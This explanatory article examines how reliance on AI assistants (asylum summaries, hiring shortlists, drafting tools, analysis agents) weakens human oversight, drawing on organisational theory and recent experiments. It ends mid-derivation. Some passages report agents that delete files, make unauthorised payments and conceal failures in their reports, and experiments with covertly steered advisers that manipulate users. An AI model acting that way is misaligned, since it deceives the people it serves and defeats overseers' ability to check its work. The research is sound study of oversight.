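# Dependence on AI assistants for information and decisions, and its effect on human oversight

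## AI assistants in everyday decisions and the purpose of human oversight

Many people now have an AI system read for them, write a first draft or pick out what deserves attention, and then make the decision themselves. A person or an organisation depends on AI assistants when they can no longer do such work as well without them. This matters for AI safety because most plans for keeping AI systems under control assign a person to check what the systems do, and that person may rely on an AI system for much of what they know about what they are checking.

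In the United Kingdom, the official who decides an asylum claim works from an interview transcript that can run to 50 pages or more. In 2024 the Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, tested a tool that summarises the transcript. According to the Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), officials who had the summary reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average than colleagues who did not, a saving of 32%, which implies about 49 minutes instead of 72. The tool went into regular use in April 2026. In an answer to Parliament that month, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026), the minister Alex Norris said that officials must still read all the evidence before they decide a claim.

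Suppose that one official breaks the rule. The official reads the summary, finds that it fits the recommendation to refuse, and approves the recommendation without opening the transcript. Formally, a person has made the decision. But if the summary left out the passage in which the claimant explained an apparent contradiction, the official could not have known from the summary that the passage existed.

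The Home Office found no sign of this in its trial. None of the 11 officials it interviewed felt that the summary had influenced their decisions, and a sample of decisions passed quality review at a similar rate with and without the tool. But the trial was not designed to detect the problem. Technical specialists read every summary beforehand and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete, so officials never saw the worst ones and the trial did not show how many they would have spotted. Spotting them would also have taken some effort, because the summaries gave no references to the transcript, which the designers left out to keep the pilot technically simple. When a member of Parliament asked how the department would keep faulty summaries away from caseworkers in regular use, Norris pointed to quality checks on interviews and decisions, and to a feedback process that the department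 was still setting out. Alsherif and Deen (2026) argue in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing for parliamentarians, that using such tools could be unlawful.

### Terms

A language model is a program, fitted to very large amounts of text, that produces new text in response to a user's input. An AI assistant is a system built on a language model that a person uses to find, summarise, rank, draft or advise. The asylum tool is an assistant with a single job, while general chatbots do all of these things. An AI agent carries out many steps by itself, such as editing files or running an analysis. The same product can be both an assistant and an agent, depending on whether it returns text to the user or acts on its own. Decision support is an older and wider category that covers any tool that gives a decision-maker information or advice and leaves the choice to them. It includes credit scores as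 well as chatbots' answers.

Human oversight means people monitoring an AI system's work, with the power to correct, stop or override it. A human in the loop is a narrower arrangement in which a person must review or approve what the system does. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) notes that the phrase has mixed origins. In aviation, the human was there to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the human often provided feedback that developers could use to train the system further. The Home Office uses the phrase about its own tools to mean that officials cannot decide a claim with the tool alone. The phrase therefore describes a person's place in a process, but not how much that person reads, understands or could change. An official can have formal authority, the recognised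 right to decide, without real authority, which is effective control over the outcome.

Reliance is acting on an AI output in a given case. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, underreliance is rejecting a correct one, and appropriate reliance avoids both mistakes. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, stress that overreliance is a behaviour, not a feeling. An official who distrusts a summary but uses it anyway because the queue is long has relied on it. Dependence takes longer to develop, and is reliance that has become hard to give up because the person or organisation can no longer do the task as well without the AI. Someone who uses an assistant every day but could stop with no loss of quality relies on it heavily without depending on it.

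### How common the practice is

Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, a tracker based on random samples of US employees, found in August 2026 that 53% reported using AI in their job at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. A year earlier the figures were 45%, 23% and 10%, according to *AI Use at Work Rises*, by Gallup's Kemp. Daily use is most common in technology (44%), finance (29%) and professional services (24%), and no other industry that Gallup tracks exceeds 17%.

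Heavy AI use is concentrated in a small group of workers, which averages don't show. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, surveyed 38,375 American adults in the summer of 2026 and found that 45% of workers used AI for their work at least once a month. The 9% of workers who reported that it saved them eight hours a week or more accounted for over half of all the hours saved. These are people's own estimates, and time saved is not a measure of dependence. Still, a worker who saves a full day every week has presumably handed over a good deal of reading and writing to AI.

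Surveys of businesses give lower numbers. In the latest round of the US Census Bureau's fortnightly survey, 25.0% of establishments used AI, with computing and publishing firms above 60%, according to a Goldman Sachs report cited by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the share was between 17% and 20%, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Part of the gap between these figures and Gallup's comes from counting all firms equally, regardless of size. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI over the winter, or 32% when firms were weighted by number of employees. Comparisons over long periods are risky because the bureau broadened its question in November 2025 and, as Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S.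 Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in October 2026 to comply with an executive order.

How people use assistants matters more here than how many people use them. Among employees who used AI at least once a year, 42% used it to consolidate information, 41% to generate ideas and 36% to learn new things, according to Gallup figures reported by HR Grapevine (2025). *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (AP-NORC, 2025) found that searching was the most common use among US adults, with 60% having used AI to look for information and 34% to write emails. Most of this work comes before a decision. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) found that frequent users at work spend less time searching and writing than they did before they had AI. Most of them noticed no change in mental effort,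 though people may not judge their own mental effort accurately.

### What oversight is for

Oversight has three purposes, and each asks something different of the person who carries it out.

The most familiar purpose of human oversight is catching errors. Language models sometimes invent material in the same fluent prose as everything else, and skilled people miss it. Ibrahim and colleagues cite lawyers who submitted a court brief containing six citations to cases that did not exist. Even when developers test a system before release, people still need to check its work, especially if it is an agent. Mitchell and colleagues argue that because developers build agents to be flexible across tasks, nobody can list in advance every sequence of actions an agent might take, so someone has to judge the actions as they happen. To catch errors, a person needs either knowledge of the subject or access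 to the underlying material, and enough time to use it.

Oversight also keeps decisions answerable to people. Someone whose asylum claim fails can expect reasons from an official who is accountable to a court or a minister. A correct decision does not meet this expectation by itself. Even if the refusal in the example was correct, the official who approved it could explain it only by repeating the summary.

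Another purpose of oversight is to stop a system that behaves badly. This matters most with agents, because they act. Mitchell and colleagues list agents that delete files without notice, leak sensitive information or make unauthorised payments, and they cite research in which agents' reports concealed their own failures. To stop such a system, an overseer must notice the problem in time, without relying wholly on the system's own account, and have a working way to halt it. This purpose is especially important in AI safety, because the system might be pursuing goals its developers never intended.

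Laws such as the European Union's AI Act turn oversight into a duty for some uses of AI.

### The argument that reliance hollows out oversight

The central worry about growing reliance rests on five premises.

1. Assistants shape the material on which people decide. A summary determines what its reader knows of a document, and a ranking determines which documents anyone opens.
2. People often fail to correct an assistant when it is wrong. Its mistakes look like the rest of its output, and checking uses up the time that the assistant was supposed to save.
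3. Continued use weakens the ability to correct. Experienced people get out of practice, and newcomers may never acquire the skill.
4. Oversight depends on that ability. A person who cannot recognise a bad output has no grounds for correcting it.
5. Nothing else makes up for the loss. Automatic checks, second reviewers and more reliable AI systems all fall short of replacing a capable human checker.

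Growing reliance on AI assistants can reduce human oversight to a formality, in which people still review outputs but approve bad ones as readily as good ones.

Premises 1 and 2 concern a single decision and could be true on the first day someone uses an assistant. Premise 3 adds change over time. Without it, there would be an ongoing problem but no reason to expect it to get worse. Premise 4 is nearly a truism for catching errors. It is less obvious for stopping a system, since a person might see that an agent is deleting the wrong files without being able to do the agent's work. Premise 5 is logically the most vulnerable, because a single adequate substitute would defeat it.

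Mitchell and colleagues defend a version of the argument that applies to AI agents, which they summarize as "oversight degrades the overseer". A user who supervises an agent has to approve a long stream of requests, many of them routine. The user becomes less attentive, loses track of the details of the work, and stops using the skills needed to step in. They do not think this is inevitable. They criticize how companies currently build and deploy agents, so their version of premise 5 is a claim about present practice. They propose remedies, including asking users to record their own view before they see the agent's and having them regularly do the task without AI.

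Ibrahim and colleagues describe a similar decline for language models in general. People who let a model do their thinking may lose the skill and motivation to solve problems alone, and with them the ability to tell when to trust the model. Their example for institutions is a hospital department that reduces human oversight as it reorganises its work around AI. Both papers are position papers, and the strength of each premise depends on the experiments they cite, which other people conducted.

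### The opposing view

The basic case for relying on AI is that people make fewer mistakes when they follow a source that is right more often than they are. If, for example, an assistant were to judge 95 cases in 100 correctly and an official working alone 85, the official would make 5 errors instead of 15 by always deferring. Rejecting good advice is therefore also a failure, even if it looks like diligence. Overriding the assistant helps only in cases where the official is more likely to be right, and the official must be able to recognize those cases.

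People have long based decisions on material that someone else prepared. Ministers work from briefs written by civil servants, and doctors act on laboratory results that they could not produce themselves. Few people who own a calculator still practise long division. On this view, dependence is a normal result of dividing labour, and losing a skill does harm only where somebody still needs it.

Mitchell and colleagues set out and answer a more cautious version, in which AI use has a modest effect on people's thinking that will fade as users adapt, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. Their main reply is that the comparison fails for agents, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise. The asylum summary fits neither description neatly, since it takes no action but can replace the document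 that the official was supposed to evaluate.

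## Who really decides: formal authority and effective influence

When an official approves a refusal after reading only a summary, the summary may have settled the outcome. The locus of a decision is any point in a process where a different judgment would have changed the result. A process can have several such points, and the final signature may not be one of them. If any official would have signed a recommendation that came with a plausible summary, replacing the official would not have changed the result, but a different summary could have.

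### Supplying the premises

Organisation theorists studied this problem in human bureaucracies decades before language models existed. The political scientist Herbert Simon treated a decision as a conclusion drawn from premises. Some premises are facts, such as what a claimant said in an interview, and others are values, such as how much doubt should count against the claimant. People who reason well from premises others picked for them tend to reach the conclusion those premises support.

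Simon's *Administrative Behavior* (1947) illustrates this with a major and a machine gunner. The gunner does the shooting, but the major probably has more influence on the battle than any single gunner, because the major deploys the forces and assigns the tasks. Here influence runs down the hierarchy, but it can also run up, since the major relies on scouts and clerks for much of what he knows about the battlefield.

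James March and Simon named one form of this upward influence "uncertainty absorption" in *Organizations* (1958, second edition 1993). It happens when someone draws inferences from evidence and passes on the inferences without the evidence. A surveyor who inspects a roof, hesitates over a damp patch and then writes "sound" has absorbed the uncertainty about the patch. The buyer can doubt the surveyor's competence but cannot assess the damp patch, because the report does not mention it. The Home Office's pilot summaries put officials in much the same position. References to the transcript would have helped them check what a summary included, but would have helped less in finding what it left out.

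The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz were also concerned with omission. In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), they criticised colleagues who measured power by looking at who won open disputes. Some people have enough power to stop an issue from coming up at all, and a researcher who studies only a town council's votes will miss them. Bachrach and Baratz were writing about people protecting their own interests. A search tool that lists a crucial document on its ninth page of results may serve nobody's interests, but the reader is still unlikely to consider the document.

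*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI systems in institutions. Before anyone makes a decision, a system may have turned need into a predicted cost or merit into a score, and those measures define the options people choose from. Ji argues that having many options offers no protection if the system has already framed one as the realistic or responsible choice. The argument is conceptual, and Ji does not estimate how often this happens.

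### A model of formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models the distinction between formal and real authority mathematically. A manager (the "principal") has the right to choose a project, and an adviser (the "agent", a human subordinate) looks for good ones. The projects all look alike until someone investigates, and at least one would be very bad. The manager has probability E of learning what every project is worth, and the adviser has probability e.

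If the manager is informed, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the adviser proposed. If only the adviser is informed, he proposes his own favourite and she approves it, because choosing blindly risks the very bad project and choosing nothing gains her nothing. If neither is informed, the adviser admits it and no project is chosen. The manager therefore approves the adviser's proposal without examining it in a share (1 − E)e of cases.

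Suppose the manager knows enough to decide in 20% of cases (E = 0.2) and the adviser in 90% (e = 0.9). The manager's own judgment then decides 20% of cases. The adviser in effect decides 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, and in the remaining 8% neither knows enough to propose anything. The manager has the right to overrule the adviser every time. But given what she knows, approval is her best choice, so she isn't being lazy by approving. Telling her to take more responsibility would not help unless she also had more time or an easier way to inform herself.

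Much depends on whether the two want the same things. Aghion and Tirole call this congruence and write it as α. In the simplest version of the model, α is the probability that the manager and the adviser prefer the same project. If B is the value of her best project and g(E) is what it costs her to be informed with probability E, her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E).

With E and e fixed, congruence doesn't change the split of 20, 72 and 8, but it does change how much the manager benefits. Before the cost of checking, she can expect about 85% of B when α = 0.9 and 56% when α = 0.5, compared with 20% without an adviser. This is a good argument for relying on advice, even from an adviser who shares her preferences only half the time.

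A record of how often she overrules him would be misleading, though. At α = 0.5, both are informed in 18% of cases and disagree in half of those, so she overrules him in 9% of all cases, which looks like active supervision. But in 36% of cases she approves a project she would have rejected had she known more.

Congruence also affects how much she chooses to check. She keeps investigating until the extra effort costs as much as it gains her, which happens when

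(1 − αe)B = g′(E),

where g′(E) is the cost of a little more checking. The term 1 − αe is the fraction of B that she can expect to lose by leaving the matter to the adviser. With e = 0.9, it is 0.55 when α = 0.5 and 0.19 when α = 0.9. If the cost of checking rises with the square of E, she will investigate about a third as often in the second case. An abler or more trusted adviser thus gets less scrutiny and more real authority. Up to a point this is sensible, so a fall in checking is not proof of complacency. The danger is that she overestimates α, because the less she checks, the fewer chances she has to find out.

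Aghion and Tirole show that a manager also checks less when a decision is urgent. If she trusts the adviser enough, she approves an urgent proposal without looking at it. Managers can also check less when they share responsibility, because each gets only part of the benefit of a good decision. Under some assumptions about how hard it is to investigate, the group as a whole is then less likely to be informed.

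The model's assumption that the adviser admits when he knows nothing fits language models badly, because they may give a confident answer anyway. If an assistant always proposed something and the manager still approved whatever she had not examined, she would approve 80% of proposals unexamined (the 72% plus the 8%), and one in ten of those would be based on no information. Whether approving them was still her best choice would depend on how bad the worst projects were.

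### Where assistants enter a decision

An assistant can take over different parts of the work that leads to a decision. In a 2000 paper, Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens, who studied how people work with machines, divided this work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. The common uses of AI assistants and agents fit the stages roughly as follows.

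| Use | Stage | What the person still does | What the person may never notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | Acquiring information | Reads and weighs the results | A relevant document missing from the results |
| Summarising | Analysing information | Draws a conclusion | A passage missing from the summary |
| Ranking | Between analysing and selecting | Chooses, usually from near the top | A good option far down the list |
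| Recommending | Selecting a decision | Approves or rejects | An alternative that nobody proposed |
| Acting | Carrying out a decision | Watches, and steps in if necessary | A step that the system took in the meantime |

The boundaries between information, analysis and decisions are loose. A summary is analysis, but it is also the only source of information for someone who reads nothing else. A ranking of 30 documents is analysis if the reader goes through all of them, but it is close to a decision if the reader stops after three.

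According to Mitchell and colleagues, governance frameworks tell people who use high-risk AI systems to keep meaningful control and make the final decision. Reserving the final decision for a person covers the selecting stage but does little about searching and summarising, which supply most of the premises. An assistant that never recommends anything can therefore greatly influence the decision. Conversely, an AI agent that books the exact train its user picked has acted without deciding anything important.

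Many AI agents work under what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation. A subordinate starts without asking, and the superior can review the work later and stop it. The superior will intervene only when the damage from going on outweighs the trouble of reversing course. A user whose AI agent edits hundreds of files will therefore probably leave many small unwanted changes in place, even after noticing them.

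### A test of influence

Aghion and Tirole concede that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest using questionnaires, checking who benefits from decisions, counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. They warn that counts of overruling need correcting, because subordinates hold back proposals they expect to fail. Job applicants who tailor their CVs to screening software are doing much the same thing as an employee who seeks the favour of the boss's deputy.

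It is tempting to use the rate at which people agree with an assistant. But an official and an assistant who both judge cases well will agree most of the time even if the official never looks at the assistant's output. To separate influence from agreement, an experimenter has to change what the assistant favours, at random, and keep everything else the same. For a choice between A and B,

influence = share choosing A when the assistant leans to A − share choosing A when it leans to B.

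If 70% of people choose A when the AI leans towards A, and 40% choose A when it leans towards the other option, the AI's influence is 30 percentage points. Zero means that the lean made no difference on average, and 100 means that it determined every choice. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes a trial in which, 86% of the time, analysts chose the option that their AI agent had been randomly assigned to favour. That is an influence of about 72 points if the two leans were equally common.

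A high score is not necessarily bad, since the assistant may be the better judge, and the test cannot show whether people would have followed the assistant when it was wrong. The test also doesn't cover options that appear in neither condition, so the experiment's designer has to think about what might be missing.

An AI assistant might pick 10 of 200 job applicants for a manager, who interviews them all and hires one. The assistant cuts the field by a factor of 20 and the manager by a factor of 10, so the assistant does more of the narrowing, although the manager does nearly all the visible work. The World Economic Forum's *The autonomy paradox* (2026), an opinion article by the company executive Tony Bader, uses a similar case to argue that a recruiter can keep the authority to choose while losing control over how the choice took shape.

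The company could test this with two defensible versions of the ranking, one that favours long experience and one that favours high scores on a skills test. It would give each version to a random half of a group of managers. Suppose 80% of the managers with the first list hire someone with long experience, compared with 35% of those with the second. The ranking's influence is then 45 percentage points, even though the assistant recommended nobody and every manager interviewed with care. More careful interviewing might not reduce it much, because the two groups were choosing among different people. The manager's judgment also made no difference for the 190 applicants who missed the list.

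The same problem arises in public consultations, where it affects arguments instead of people. When a government asks for views on a proposal, thousands of people may reply in their own words, and officials have to summarise the replies for ministers. The UK government's Consult tool uses a language model to sort the replies into themes.

Suppose 6,000 people respond to a plan to license market stalls, and 300 of them object that the fee would ruin part-time traders. If an AI tool sorts these objections into their own theme, the minister learns of a specific problem with an obvious remedy, a lower fee for part-timers. If it puts them with 1,500 other answers under "concerns about cost", the report is still accurate, but the minister learns only that people dislike paying fees. A department could measure the influence of the sorting by giving officials one version or the other at random and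 comparing how many recommend the lower fee. Officials can check that answers belong under a theme by reading a sample. But to discover that a theme is missing, they would have to read answers with an open mind about what the themes should be, and the tool was meant to save them that work.

### Whether human staff are any different

One objection is that personnel departments drew up shortlists and civil servants sorted consultation responses long before language models existed. The objection is correct about the mechanism, since Simon, March, Aghion and Tirole were all writing about human organisations, and the formula (1 − E)e applies to any adviser. A shift of real authority to whoever prepares the material is therefore not in itself an argument against AI. Whether the shift is tolerable with AI assistants depends on whether the things that make it tolerable with human staff also work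 with them.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, an adviser's interests diverge from the manager's because some projects help the adviser's career or give him less work. An AI assistant has no career to advance, which gives it a partial advantage over a human adviser. But the way its developer trained it or an employer configured it may still bias its outputs, and users may find this bias harder to detect than a colleague's ambition.

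There is also less reason to leave an assistant alone. Human subordinates make less effort when they expect their superior to overrule them, so Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best to give its managers more subordinates than they can comfortably supervise, since an overloaded manager interferes less and her staff show more initiative. An assistant, however, does not search less thoroughly today because its user rejected an answer yesterday. Supervising it lightly therefore saves the manager time, but the loss of control brings no gain in initiative.

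Human staff are easier to hold accountable than AI assistants. A civil servant who leaves out an inconvenient passage can lose a promotion or have to explain the omission to a court. An assistant cannot bear a penalty, so blame tends to fall on the person who signed, who may have had little control. Aghion and Tirole describe a view, then gaining ground among legal specialists, that liability should take account of real authority, so directors who oversee fewer activities should bear more responsibility for each. By the same reasoning, an official with an impossible caseload would bear less of the blame, and whoever set the caseload would bear more.

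Kolt (2026), in the *Notre Dame Law Review*, finds that AI agents raise problems that agency law and economics have long dealt with in human representatives, including hidden information, discretion and loyalty. Kolt also argues that the conventional solutions have limits for AI agents.

The speed of AI assistants makes the manager's position worse. Suppose she has time to examine 20 proposals a week. If human advisers send her 100, she can examine one in five, as in the earlier example. If AI assistants raise the number to 400, E falls to 0.05, and the share that goes through on the adviser's word rises from 72% to about 86%, even though nobody has changed the rules or become careless. Assistants could reverse the effect if they also made checking faster, but organisations often adopt them to increase output. Offices that use the same model may also share a blind spot, whereas human advisers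 tend to have different ones.

Management scholar Nicolai Foss applied Aghion and Tirole's distinction to AI agents in his November 2026 essay "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". According to Heil's *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion* (2026), Foss accepts that AI agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense, but argues that they can still strongly influence a decision without formally making it. For example, a manager may approve an investment that an agent had in practice settled by collecting and analysing the figures.

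Foss thinks a reviewer needs enough expertise to see what would make a recommendation questionable, and enough time, information and freedom from pressure to be able to reject it. The reviewer must also judge independently, because someone who adopts the agent's assumptions before looking at the evidence may review conscientiously and still add little. Heil gives an example from a workshop on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, where users checked that an answer had sources but not whether the sources were up to date. Foss does not want people involved in every decision, and he accepts that AI may handle some better.

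*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) reports that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights took a similar position on automated decisions in September 2026. The committee held that a reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach a view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

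This standard requires more checking than Aghion and Tirole's manager would choose to do. She stops when more checking is no longer worth the effort, which happens early if her adviser is good. A reviewer who had to form an independent view of every case would need E to be close to 1. The adviser would then contribute almost nothing to the choice, and the reviewer would lose much of the time the advice was supposed to save.

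## How summaries, drafts and advice change what people decide

People are poor judges of how independent their own views are, so researchers vary what an AI assistant supplies and compare the resulting decisions. Most of the strongest experiments appeared in 2025 and 2026. They measured influence in different ways, so their results cannot be compared to tell whether, for example, a summary sways people more than a draft.

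### Summaries

A summary can mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose a customer praises a pair of headphones for two paragraphs and then complains that the battery died within a month. A summary that keeps the praise and shortens the complaint to "some battery issues" is accurate but more favorable than the review.

Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) at the University of California San Diego measured how often summaries change the sentiment of the original text in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* Four language models summarised 1,000 news interviews from CNN and the American radio network NPR, and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled every original and every summary as positive, negative or neutral. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases.

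Results varied a good deal around that average. On product reviews, three of the models changed the label about 15% of the time, while the fourth, Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini, changed it 34.5% of the time. On news interviews, all four changed it between 22% and 26% of the time. Most of the changes were mild, into or out of neutral. Reversals between praise and criticism made up at most 4% of any model's review summaries and at most 1% of its interview summaries.

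The true rate may be lower, because GPT-4o-mini's labelling mistakes can look like changes of tone. If it mislabelled one text in 20 at random, about one pair in ten would appear to differ even if every summary kept its source's tone. The four models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. Alessa and colleagues found a weaker bias towards the beginning of a text. In about 6% of cases, the summary resembled the opening third of the source noticeably more than the middle third. This is harder to call a fault, since journalists and reviewers often put the most important things first.

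The San Diego group tested separately whether readers act on these changes of tone. They had 70 people read either original product reviews or a model's summaries of them and say whether they would buy the product. Those who read summaries said yes in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the originals. The gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of more than 60%, although the university publicised it as people being 32% more likely to buy.

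The two results are hard to reconcile. In the count of 1,000 reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which should discourage buyers if it has any effect. Perhaps the products in the purchase experiment happened to have flattering summaries, or perhaps short, tidy text sells products better than rambling text, whatever its tone. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, because it compared summaries with originals, which differ in length and detail as well as tone. Comparing a kind summary with a harsh one of the same review would isolate the effect of tone. Another limitation is that participants did not spend their own money.

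News summaries also contain plain errors. In a test that the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union published in October 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that AI assistants gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, most often with the sources.

### Drafts

An assistant that drafts text can influence what people think as well as what they write. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026), in *Science Advances*, ran two experiments in which a total of 2,582 people wrote short pieces on contested issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing in schools. Some of them had an autocomplete tool, which offered to finish their sentences as they typed and which the researchers had set to favour one side.

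In a survey after the writing task, people who had used the tool expressed attitudes closer to the position its suggestions favored than did people who had written without it. Most of them neither noticed that the suggestions were slanted nor thought the suggestions had affected them. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect.

To check whether people had simply learned something from the suggestions, the researchers had another group read arguments for the same side as a plain list. The list changed people's views less than the tool did, so writing with the tool had an effect beyond the information it supplied. A plausible explanation is that people partly work out what they believe from what they have said, and a writer who accepts half a sentence in favour of standardised tests has now argued for them. The experiments are consistent with this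 explanation but do not prove it. The researchers measured attitudes soon after the task, so the shift may fade.

Most AI assistants have no instructions to take sides, but they may still push a text in a particular direction. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) examines three kinds of writing for this effect.

They first asked 100 Americans to write an essay on the question "Does money lead to happiness?" They randomly chose 55 people who could use a chatbot in any way they liked, while the other 45 could not use one. Of the 55, 28 hardly used it to produce text, and 12 of those refused to let it write any of the essay. The other 27 had it write a large part. Essays by these heavy users were nearly 70% more likely to stay neutral. For example, if 30 in 100 essays written without AI were neutral, an increase of that size would raise the number to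 about 50.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the experiment randomised access to the chatbot but people chose how heavily to use it. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness is probably more likely to have the chatbot write the essay, and more likely to write a neutral essay without help. A language model was also used to classify the essays as neutral. And neutrality is a sensible answer to this question, so a rise in neutral essays doesn't show that quality fell.

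A further test, by Abdulhai and colleagues, avoids the problem of self-selection. It used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had revised after an expert commented on each one. The researchers gave the same essays and comments to three language models and compared the models' revisions with the students'. The students made fairly small changes in many different directions, while the models' changes were larger and all went in much the same direction.

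This happened even when the researchers asked the models only to correct the grammar. In one essay, the student had written that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks, so America was perhaps not ready for them. After a grammar edit by a Claude Haiku model, the essay said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits. The edit kept the conclusion that America was not ready, but reversed the reason for it and removed the "perhaps". A careful writer would probably catch that, but the test did not measure how many writers would, because none had the chance to accept or reject the models' edits.

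Some drafts feed directly into decisions. Academic conferences choose papers using scored written reviews, and an earlier analysis had classed 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, as AI-generated or heavily AI-edited. Abdulhai and colleagues found that such reviews gave scores one point higher on average, and put less weight on the research's clarity and significance and more on whether others could reproduce it and apply it at larger scale. Reviewers who rely on AI to write their reviews may already be more lenient, so the model may not have caused the whole difference. But a reviewer who pastes in a generated review adopts its standards along with its wording, and the conference's organisers receive what looks like another expert's opinion of what matters in a paper.

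### Recommendations from a biased adviser

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) at the University of Washington studied recommendations in hiring by having 528 people screen CVs for 16 occupations. For each job, participants saw several equally qualified candidates, some white and some from another racial group, and one unqualified candidate, included to disguise the study's purpose. Some participants worked alone. Others saw recommendations that appeared to come from an AI system, but the researchers had written them to show no racial preference, a moderate one or a severe one.

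People who worked alone, or with unbiased AI recommendations, chose candidates of different races at about the same rate. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. This happened whichever group the recommendations favoured, so participants were not just using the AI to justify their own prejudices. Some followed recommendations that they rated as poor or unimportant.

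These participants had more control than the manager with the shortlist of 10 from 200, since they could read every candidate's CV. Reading the CVs did not protect them, perhaps because the CVs gave no reason to prefer anyone. When two candidates look equal, following a recommendation is as good a way to choose as any, and the person who follows it makes no identifiable mistake. The harm shows up only across many decisions, when equally qualified candidates from one group are repeatedly passed over.

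In an experiment published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues asked 233 people to rate options in everyday dilemmas before and after consulting an AI adviser whose recommendations were worse than the alternatives (Nonalgorithmic, *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful*, 2026). Some dilemmas were financial, such as choosing a fitness tracker, and others were emotional, such as handling a fight with a close friend. Each had four options, one of which the researchers had designed to be the best in the circumstances. The three inferior options included a product that locks the buyer into a subscription and, for the emotional dilemmas, avoidance and self-blame.

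The experiment compared three advisers: one was neutral, one had secret instructions to promote an inferior option, and one had the same instructions plus a set of known influence tactics. The two misaligned advisers multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer the inferior option by five to eight. Suppose 10 people in 100 would have preferred it anyway, which is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by six makes them 6 to 9, or 40 people in 100. The largest shifts were 38 percentage points for financial choices and 20 for emotional ones.

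Because the experiment had a best answer, it supports premise 2 of the argument about oversight, that people often fail to correct an assistant when it is wrong. Most of the other experiments on summaries and drafts show only that an assistant changes what people decide, which is premise 1. However, Sabour and colleagues designed their advisers to mislead people. People may catch more of an assistant's mistakes when they are unintentional, because the assistant does not choose arguments to hide them.

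### Advice without a single right answer

Many professional decisions have no right answer that anyone could look up. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a trial by Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin that Anthropic published in October 2026, studied decisions of this kind. The researchers recruited 50 people who work in causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions. Each spent about an hour analysing data with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for programming and data work.

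The participants played the lead analyst of a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members a subsidised advisory service. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3% to 4%. Participants had to submit an estimate of the gain, an uncertainty range and a recommendation.

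They faced four analytical decisions and then the recommendation itself. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) sets out the two defensible options for each.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in level | Difference-in-differences |
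| Which farms to cover | The full membership | Enrolled farms only |
| How to weight farms | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the farms in the programme changed over time with how much the others changed. Each of these decisions can affect the conclusion. If the advisers persuaded farmers to buy more fertiliser, harvests per hectare might rise well past the board's threshold while harvests per dollar hardly moved. An analyst who chose the first measure would report a success, but one who chose the second might not, and both could defend their choice.

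For each of a participant's five decisions, a coin flip determined which option the agent would lean towards. The agent was given these positions in hidden instructions, which also required it to argue honestly, leave the data alone and change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) reports that no participant suspected the agent's position had been set in advance.

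On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the option that the agent favoured 86% of the time. This is a share of decisions, although *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* (Wright, 2026) reports it as a share of people. The effect of 72 percentage points that Herdagdelen and colleagues also report is the same result on a different scale.

To see why, call the two options A and B. Let *a* be the share of people who choose A when the agent leans to A, and *b* the share who choose B when it leans to B. If the coin favours each option equally often,

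agreement = (*a* + *b*) / 2.

When the agent leans to B, a share of 1 − *b* choose A. The gap between the two leans is therefore

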